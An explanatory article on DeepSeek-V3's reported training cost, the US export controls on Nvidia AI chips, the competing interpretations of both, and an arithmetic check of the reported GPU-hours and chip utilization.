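# DeepSeek's reported training costs and its access to restricted chips

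## What DeepSeek reported and which chips the United States restricted

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It publishes their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run them. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called DeepSeek-V3 with $5.576 million worth of computing time on H800s, chips that the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That was far less than most people thought the leading American models had cost, and two disputes followed, over what the figure measures and which chips DeepSeek used. The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China, and some Americans doubted that DeepSeek had used only permitted ones.

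Liang Wenfeng, an engineer from Zhejiang University, founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and is its chief executive. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had started with two classmates and that trades using computer models, provided both money and hardware. The fund built its first computing cluster in 2019, and by 2021, before the first US restrictions on such chips, Liang was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project. Any account of DeepSeek's chips therefore has to include the fund's purchases from before the company existed.

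### What the $5.576 million covers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well. Most of the work is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's case. DeepSeek then added a stage that lengthened the text V3 can handle at once, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. At this point a model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by fine-tuning it on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

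DeepSeek measured these stages in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does the arithmetic in AI training, and one GPU working for one hour makes one GPU-hour. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the company broke the total down like this:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
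| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek calculated the dollar column by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It trained on 2,048 H800s in what it called "our cluster", so $5.576 million is roughly what an outsider would have paid to rent the same hours at that price. DeepSeek did not present the figure as money it had paid. Each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, so pre-training took a little under two months.

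DeepSeek limited the claim in the sentence after the total. The costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3", it wrote, and leave out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to find out how much that component contributes.) The figure is for what analysts call the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Research compute is a much wider category that covers all the computing a company uses to develop models, including experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data as well as final training runs. The $5.576 million is therefore not the full cost of developing V3, let alone of running the company.

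Checking such a figure also involves training compute and utilization. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Utilization, often abbreviated MFU, is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses. At half the utilization, the same training takes twice the GPU-hours.

V3's FLOP count is kept down by its "mixture of experts" design, in which the model has many sub-networks but sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and the arithmetic per token depends mainly on the active ones.

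### V3 and R1

Most people heard of the figure through another model, R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 and released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they first applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then made R1 by training V3-Base again, with several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

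DeepSeek first published a separate, much smaller figure for R1 in September 2025. The cost table in the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours (about 198 hours on 512 H800s), R1 took 41,000, and creating data for fine-tuning took 5,000. The table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

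The two figures are easy to confuse. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of the "market-shaking" model as $300,000 in its subheading, but mentions the roughly $6 million spent on the base model only in the article itself. The two published totals add up to about $5.87 million.

During V3's post-training, DeepSeek also "distilled" reasoning ability from an R1-series model it had not yet released, meaning that it trained V3 on that model's outputs. The 5,000 hours for V3's post-training can hardly include training that model if it took anything close to the 147,000 hours for the published R1.

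On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, erasing more than $589 billion of its market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. This was the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in US history (Nusca, 2025).

### The rules of 2022 and the chips Nvidia built around them

Export controls are rules on what companies may sell abroad, to whom and on what terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on AI chips. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China must apply to the Bureau for a licence, and the Bureau can refuse.

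The United States first restricted exports of Nvidia's AI chips on 26 August 2022, according to Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia*. It restricted the A100, then Nvidia's main data-centre chip, and the H100, which had not yet gone on sale. Nvidia's filing, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, shows that the restriction also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

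A general rule followed on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) used it to create a new control category for high-performance chips, 3A090, and announced that it would review most licence applications for China under a presumption of denial. Parts of the rule took effect on 7, 12 and 21 October. The Bureau said it aimed to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. The rule also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, a US list that restricts exports by buyer rather than by type of chip. Exports to organisations on the list need a licence, which the government usually refuses.

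According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, category 3A090 covered chips that met both of two thresholds: they could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions, and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800.

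The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links to other chips. It cut the A100's link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was an H100 slowed in the same way. Fudzilla, citing a Chinese chip industry source who had spoken to Reuters, put the H800's link at about half the speed of the H100's. SemiAnalysis judged that both versions performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI work, and wrote that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

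It is hard to tell from V3 how much the slower link hindered DeepSeek. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its sub-networks over many chips, so data has to travel constantly between them. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the computation, so its engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that does both at the same time. But DeepSeek traced the problem to traffic between servers of eight chips each, which goes over a separate network at 50 gigabytes a second. The link that Nvidia had slowed connects chips inside a server, and DeepSeek gave its speed as 160 gigabytes a second.

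### The rule of October 2023 and the H800

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau announced a revision that dropped link speed from the test. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Bureau did this because it had concluded that the China versions offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A data-centre chip now needs a regular licence for China if its processing score is 4,800 or more, as the H800's is. It also needs one if the score is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. CSET says officials may have added this second threshold because they worried about Chinese companies training large models on greater numbers of weaker chips.

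Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, predicted that the revision would "significantly slow" China's development of next-generation leading models. Analysts usually measure such slowing by the capability gap, which is how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on tests.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set the new rule to take effect on 17 November 2023. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-centre chips, including the H800 and A800, applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

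Nvidia then offered China the H20, which *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes as designed to meet the US limits. Those limits no longer covered link speed, so Nvidia had to reduce the chip's computing power instead. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the H20 also needed a licence (Fortune, 2025), and Washington has changed its policy more than once since. Nvidia could never sell the H200 or Blackwell chips to China without a licence. In its October 2023 filing, reproduced in full in *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* (Zuhair), Nvidia stated that the licence requirement extended to future chips above the thresholds.

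| Chip | What it is | Changes for China | First restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's main data-centre chip from 2020 | None; the A800 was the China version, with a slower link | August 2022 (A800: October 2023) |
| H100 | Its successor, the first of the "Hopper" generation | None; the H800 was the China version | August 2022 |
| H800 | Hopper chip for China | Link to other chips cut to about half the H100's speed | October 2023 |
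| H20 | Hopper chip for China, made after the 2023 rule | Computing power cut to stay under the new limits | April 2025 |
| H200 | Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 | None | From its launch |
| Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | The generation after Hopper | None | From its launch |

So a Chinese company could lawfully import H800s until 23 October 2023 if they came from Nvidia, and until 17 November at the latest. The controls apply to exports, re-exports and transfers inside China, but they did not require anyone to stop using chips that had already arrived. CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on the stocks they had imported earlier. DeepSeek could train V3 in 2024 on H800s from 2023 without breaking the chip rules, and 2,048 H800s is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips Nvidia had shipped in versions made for China. An H100 in a Chinese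 data centre is harder to explain, because the licence requirement for sending H100s to China was in place before the chip went on sale.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese firm could not buy controlled chips for a data centre in another country without a licence. CSET pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced chips from foreign cloud providers, including American ones, an arrangement known as remote access.

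## Four views of what the figure and the chips show

People drew four main conclusions from what DeepSeek reported about V3's cost and chips. Some took the low cost as proof that US export controls cannot stop China from matching the most capable models in the world. Some thought the cost figure was misleading because DeepSeek is a rich company with a lot of chips. Others accepted the figure but still thought the controls were important. Some, mostly in Washington, believed DeepSeek had used chips it should never have had and the United States should enforce its rules better.

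### The low cost is real, and controls cannot hold China back

The case against the controls appeared within days of R1's release. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary of 29 January, argues that American companies had little reason to use their chips efficiently because they had so many. They had assumed that better models need ever more computing power, and Amazon and Meta were putting billions of dollars into data centres. Chinese engineers knew they could not get the best hardware on that scale, so they worked on training methods that need less of it. If, as the commentary puts it, "scarcity fosters innovation", the controls may even have sped up Chinese AI. Once China learned to make leading chips itself, it would then have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

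Brookings made this conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims proving accurate. The commentary also mentions two older weaknesses of the controls: a black market in restricted chips and remote access to chips in other countries. It recommends that the United States try to get ahead of China by investing at home rather than try to slow it down.

Others reacted similarly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, rejected the Sputnik comparison but agreed that R1 showed how fast China could innovate around the hardware restrictions, at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs.

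The best-known critic of the controls is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who argued mainly from the chip market. At the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he concluded that "the export control was a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that Chinese technology had taken the rest. Chinese researchers were still doing AI research, he said, and would use the second-best chips if they could not get enough from Nvidia. According to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, he also said that the controls had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster.

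Huang also explained why weaker Chinese chips might be good enough. Unlike a phone, a data centre has room for two or four weak chips in place of a strong one. This takes more electricity and space, but China has cheap power and plenty of land.

A week later, Huang told investors that "China's AI moves on with or without US chips" (NVIDIA, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). He said that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and that the open question was whether they would build on American hardware. He argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger abroad. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. On the same call, it reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could no longer sell to China and said it would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

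Huang's argument does not depend on the $5.576 million figure, so someone who doubts that V3 was cheap can still agree with him that the controls failed. In Taipei he even said that DeepSeek had increased the amount of computing the world needs by "maybe 100 to 1000 times", because a reasoning model does much more work for each answer.

### The headline figure misleads

In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, the AI hardware analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the press's "$6M" headline about DeepSeek wrong. They compared it to giving the price of one item in a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Among other things, the figure left out the work on multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that cuts the memory a model needs while it is answering. That work took a team several months and a good deal of GPU time.

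They compared DeepSeek with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, cost tens of millions of dollars, yet Anthropic raised billions from Google and Amazon. It needed that money because a developer also has to run experiments, gather and clean data, and pay its staff.

Patel and colleagues also disputed the idea that DeepSeek was a hedge fund's "side project". They pointed to the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021 and estimated DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well above $500 million. They thought DeepSeek deliberately left a figure for computing out of the first published version of the R1 paper because it would have revealed more chips than the company's story suggested. They still rated DeepSeek the best lab in the world among those that publish their models' weights.

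Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, made a similar case in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Lambert considers the GPU-hours of a final run a useful measure of how efficiently a developer trains, but calls it "deceptive" to multiply them by a rental price and present the result as the cost of the model. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for its Tülu 3 model, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only the last of them. Lambert guessed that a year of running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million.

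Lambert later noted that the complaint was mostly about the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had plainly stated what it left out. But Lambert saw a motive for stressing the low number. AI companies like to boast about how much computing they have, partly because it helps them recruit. A Chinese company under export controls can instead boast that it does more with less, and Lambert admitted they would probably do the same in its place.

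None of this shows whether the controls work. A rich company could have bought its chips before the rules began, legally under them, or in breach of them. Patel and colleagues themselves attribute DeepSeek's large cluster to the lag before the controls took hold.

### The figure is about right, and controls still matter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took DeepSeek's figure of roughly $6 million at face value and still defended the export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He cautioned that outsiders can check V3's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier.

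Amodei's essay starts from two patterns. First, models get steadily better with more training compute. For example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Second, the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling as developers find better methods. Amodei guesses that it falls about fourfold a year.

Amodei used these to work out how cheap V3 ought to have been:

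- Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". At a fourfold fall per year, an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by the time of V3.
- V3 was not equally good. Amodei put it behind by a factor of about two, which means that a model of V3's quality would have needed only half the compute to begin with.
- Together these make six to eight times cheaper, and Amodei used eight.

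Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller drop than expected from the trend. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". What he considered new was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

Amodei argued that cheaper training does not lead companies to spend less. If a new method doubles efficiency, they train a better model for the same money, because the better model is worth more to them. He therefore expected spending to keep rising until someone built AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He thought this would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such systems, and China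 might put more of its effort into military uses. If it did not, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead.

The few tens of thousands of chips that DeepSeek reportedly had hardly matter on that scale. Amodei did not think the controls were designed to stop so small a number. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. He described DeepSeek's chips as a mix of H800s that had probably arrived before the ban, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that were very likely smuggled. He saw even this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s.

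Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who both write on AI policy, date the effective controls from October 2023, because for DeepSeek's purposes an H800 performed much like an H100. They add that since companies could keep the chips they already had, a ban starts to hurt only when they need more chips or replacements. In early 2025 Chinese companies were still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips each, while American companies were building for hundreds of thousands. If the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train, the controls would constrain Chinese developers.

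Heim and Huang also distinguished two effects of efficiency. The access effect is that better methods let a small developer reach a level that only large ones had reached before. The performance effect is that a large developer can use the same methods on a bigger cluster to get a more powerful system. They therefore thought people should be glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 B200s.

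Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically spend 60% to 80% of their compute on deployment, which means running finished models for users. So even if the controls cannot stop a single training run, they can limit how many people a Chinese company serves and how much synthetic training data it generates with its own models. Heim and Huang expected controls to delay the spread of AI abilities rather than stop it, and thought governments should use that time to prepare defences. Heim and Ashley Lin called for better controls in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson: America Needs Smarter Export Controls* (2025).

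Gregory Allen directs an AI policy centre at CSIS. In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the House science committee, he judged separately two claims that commentators usually made together. He saw "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry, but he thought it simply wrong to claim that advanced AI does not need huge numbers of the best chips.

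The merit came from a mistake in 2022. Government sources told Allen that officials had expected the first rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design something better for China. Instead, Nvidia took A100s it had already made and blew fuses inside them to slow their links. Former officials said the government knew by December 2022 that its rule would not work as intended, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023.

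Allen traced much of DeepSeek's success to a gap that the government had since closed. Allen judged that DeepSeek's January 2025 models matched the best American models of the previous summer. CyberScoop reported that the important question at the hearing was where Chinese AI would be "if U.S. policy had been different". Allen worried less about DeepSeek than about Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips might one day replace Nvidia's in Chinese data centres.

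People who defend the controls often quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2024, five months before V3, a Chinese journalist asked him about plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang answered, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same results. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. Heim and Huang cite this as a fourfold compute disadvantage, but Liang was describing how much computing Chinese methods needed, not how many chips Chinese companies had. He said DeepSeek was trying to close the gap.

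Two years later Liang apparently still saw chips as the main limit. According to meeting minutes that Zhang quoted in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* in July 2026, he told investors, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." Fan and Li (2026) were more careful in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, calling the viral comments "widely attributed" to Liang.

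### DeepSeek relied on restricted chips

Some members of Congress and US officials thought DeepSeek had depended on chips that the rules should have kept from it. A House select committee on competition with China published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. Its recommendations include stronger controls and incentives for industry insiders to report violations, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025). On 16 April the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive with concerns about DeepSeek's potential use of the company's chips.

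If they were right, V3 is poor evidence of what a Chinese company can do without restricted chips. DeepSeek's own account is not enough to settle whether they were right. As Allen pointed out, if DeepSeek said it had used H100s, it would be admitting it broke US law, so it would have reason to name only H800s even if it had also used other chips.

In 2026 the suspicion moved to Blackwell chips. Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) that US officials feared Chinese firms had bought them through subsidiaries abroad. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented evidence of Blackwell use, based on the published weights of DeepSeek's newer models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimated in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth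 of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China across all companies. Liang may have conceded that DeepSeek has some access to restricted chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leaked minutes have Liang telling investors that larger Chinese companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Nvidia rejected the accusations. It called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant" in a statement that Amodei quotes, and Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia also had to explain why it billed nearly 20% of its revenue in early 2025 to Singapore. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on the NVIDIA call that large customers use Singapore for invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere. Orders by US-based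 customers accounted for over 99% of the revenue from H100, H200 and Blackwell data-centre chips billed there.

Researchers outside the chip industry were also cautious. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had got round the controls. The researchers could not independently confirm the 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on that hardware. Allen, citing the analyst Ben Thompson, added that many of those methods are ideal for chips with slow links. That suggests DeepSeek had many H800s, but it does not prove that it had no other chips.

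### Where the views conflict

These views are largely compatible. Like Lambert, Amodei distinguishes the cost of one model from the cost of research, and he still accepts the $6 million figure. He also thinks that smugglers probably supplied some of DeepSeek's chips, and Allen asked Congress for more money and enforcement agents for the Bureau of Industry and Security. One can consistently believe that DeepSeek counted its GPU-hours correctly, that they account for a small part of its spending, that some of its chips were illegal, and that the controls slow China down.

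The controls can also slow China and motivate it at the same time. Kok, Yew and Ng reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (2026) that when Washington tightened its rules again in late 2026, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, while China pushed harder for self-reliance. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) likewise said the curbs reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

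Something similar may be true of training methods. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish techniques that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of computing. In their tests on small models, techniques of the first kind together had the same effect as up to 3.5 times as much computing. A country short of chips can still use these techniques. But the researchers place mixture of experts, the design behind V3, among the techniques that need scale. They conclude that hardware controls may slow progress but cannot stop all of it.

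Analysts disagree about why DeepSeek became so efficient. Brookings credits chip scarcity. Amodei credits very talented engineers and denies that export controls were the main cause. Heim and Huang suggest nearly the opposite of Brookings, that DeepSeek may have needed many chips to develop its efficient methods because finding them takes a lot of trial and error. If they are right, tighter controls in 2022 would have made DeepSeek less efficient.

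People also draw opposite policies from the same fact. Brookings counts the black market in chips as a reason to doubt the controls, while the select committee treats possible violations as a reason to enforce them. No count of DeepSeek's chips will settle that. Evidence can help with five other questions:

- Is the arithmetic right? Could 2,048 H800s have trained a model like V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in the reported time? Brookings and Amodei both built on the figure without checking it.
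- What did V3 cost with the experiments, failed runs, staff and hardware included, and which American figures can one fairly set beside it?
- How many chips did DeepSeek hold, and of which kinds? Amodei first spoke of 50,000 H100s in interviews, then corrected this to 50,000 Hopper chips of several kinds. The difference matters because H100s were never legal in China.
- How did DeepSeek get them? It could have bought them before a ban, bought versions that were still legal, rented them abroad or used smugglers, and only some of these would break US law.
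- Did the controls slow DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, compared with what they would have done without them? Jensen Huang looked at China in 2025 and saw that nothing had changed. Heim and Sihao Huang thought it too early to tell.

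## Whether the $5.576 million calculation is right

DeepSeek multiplied a number of GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800. The price is easier to check than the number of hours. The table shows what the same hours would cost at $1.50 or $3.

| Stage | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $3,996,000 | $5,328,000 | $7,992,000 |
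| Context extension | 119,000 | $178,500 | $238,000 | $357,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $4,182,000 | $5,576,000 | $8,364,000 |

The training cost would reach $50 million only if an H800 rented for about $18 an hour. The assumed $2 also agrees with a rough estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* by Press (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Press estimates that a GPU costs $10,000 a year, mostly for the purchase, or $1.14 an hour. Running costs may add 50% to 100%, bringing the total to between $1.71 and $2.28 an hour.

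The pre-training hours are exactly 14.8 times 180,000, the number of hours DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens, so DeepSeek probably calculated them from a training speed rather than adding up the hours its chips were switched on. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers about the company's hardware, gives a speed that fits the reported hours. In its tests, 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with one way of wiring the cluster and almost the same number with another. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours.

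But that assumes the chips ran for 54 days without a pause. The same paper reports that dropped network links and server crashes often force costly restarts. If DeepSeek's chips were idle for a tenth of the time, renting them would have cost about $0.6 million more.

The hours for context extension look high for the number of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 126 billion tokens in this stage, less than 1% of the pre-training total, but used 4.5% as many hours. The reason is that longer texts need more arithmetic per token, because attention, a part of the model, compares each token with all the earlier ones in the text. A rough count from the model dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives about three times as much arithmetic per token as in pre-training, while the hours per token rose about fivefold. DeepSeek did the attention arithmetic in a slower, more precise number format,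 which would explain at least some of the remaining difference.

Post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or two and a half hours on the whole cluster. At pre-training speed, that is enough to process 28 billion tokens, about 18,500 for each of the 1.5 million examples DeepSeek used for fine-tuning. This also leaves time for a short round of reinforcement learning, but not a long one.

### From the size of the model to the speed of each chip

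One can also start from the model and work out how much arithmetic its training needed. The usual rule is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

When a model processes a token, it multiplies by each active parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about four more FLOP per parameter. For V3 the rule gives:

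6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Outsiders can check the model's size because DeepSeek published the weights. Ege Erdil did so shortly after R1's release in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 256 sub-networks, or "experts", and each expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. That makes about 653 billion parameters, nearly all of the model's 671 billion. A token passes through only eight of the 256 experts in each layer. If every token had used every parameter, pre-training would have needed 18 times as much arithmetic and, at the same speed per chip, would have cost about $97 million.

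Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. Utilization is that speed divided by the chip's peak speed, but an H800 has more than one peak speed. It calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia also sells Hopper chips both as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster module for large servers (SXM).

| Peak speed assumed | Trillion FLOP a second | V3's utilization |
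|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, SXM module | 989 | 35% |
| 8-bit numbers, PCIe card | 1,513 | 23% |
| 8-bit numbers, SXM module | 1,979 | 17% |

These peaks are for the H100, which matches the H800 in this kind of arithmetic. NVIDIA's data sheet lists peaks twice as high, but they apply to a mode that skips some multiplications by zero. Lockwood's technical notes on the H100 list the peaks with and without that mode.

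Erdil arrived at 23% by assuming 8-bit numbers and PCIe cards. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek uses SXM modules, which makes the figure 17% by Erdil's method. DeepSeek reports 38.9% because it compares each chip's speed with the 16-bit peak and counts the arithmetic for attention, which the rule of six leaves out. With attention included, V3 needs 250 billion FLOP per token instead of 222 billion, and each chip runs at 385 trillion FLOP a second.

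None of these percentages is quite right, because DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers but kept attention and some other parts at higher precision. People who quote 23% and 35% may therefore agree about how fast the chips ran.

Utilization is a better check on whether the hours are normal. In a separate study of AI companies' research spending, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. Based on the 8-bit peak of an SXM module, V3's pre-training would then take 1.3 to 3.1 million GPU-hours and cost $2.6 million to $6.1 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million hours is towards the upper end of that range.

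### Why the chips ran so far below their peak

Erdil thought the reported hours were "if anything high" for a model of this design. To Erdil the puzzle was why V3 had cost so much, and the answer was mostly communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips, so nearly every token has to travel to other chips and back in each of the 58 layers. Erdil estimated how long that would take with no special measures:

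- In each layer, the token's current state, a list of 7,168 numbers, has to go to eight experts. At two bytes a number, over 58 layers and 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to about 10²⁰ bytes.
- The network between servers can deliver about 50 gigabytes a second to each chip. At that speed, 2,048 chips need 11 days and 7 hours to receive it all.
- That is only the way out. The experts' results have to come back, and the backward pass needs similar traffic again. Communication alone could easily take more than the 55 days that the whole run lasted.

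DeepSeek reduced this traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers and sending it to each server only once. It also sent the outgoing numbers in 8-bit form, which halves the bytes. Together these measures would cut Erdil's figure of 11 days for outgoing traffic to under three. The DualPipe schedule then ran most of the remaining communication at the same time as computation.

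According to Zhao and colleagues, hiding the communication time still occupied up to 20 of the processor blocks on each chip during training, and those blocks could not do the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek also split V3's layers into 16 consecutive groups on different chips, so at the start and end of every training step some chips were idle while they waited for others. This waiting took about two of the 20 seconds in each step.

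*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by Nvidia's engineers on the company's training software, puts unoptimized communication at up to 60% of training time for a model like V3. Large matrix multiplications, the work GPUs do best, took about 70% of the time in Llama 3 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token, but less than half in V3. V3's many small experts require many small multiplications, and sorting tokens by expert also takes time.

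V3's design saves a lot of arithmetic but wastes part of the saving. Low utilization is expected with this design and is not a sign that DeepSeek misreported its GPU hours.

### Checks by people outside DeepSeek

The same Nvidia report has the best outside test of DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours. Nvidia's engineers ran V3's training on 1,024 H100s and measured 1,412 tokens a second per chip, compared with the 1,543 implied by DeepSeek's figures. At Nvidia's speed, pre-training would have taken 2.91 million GPU-hours and cost $5.8 million, about 9% more than DeepSeek reported for pre-training.

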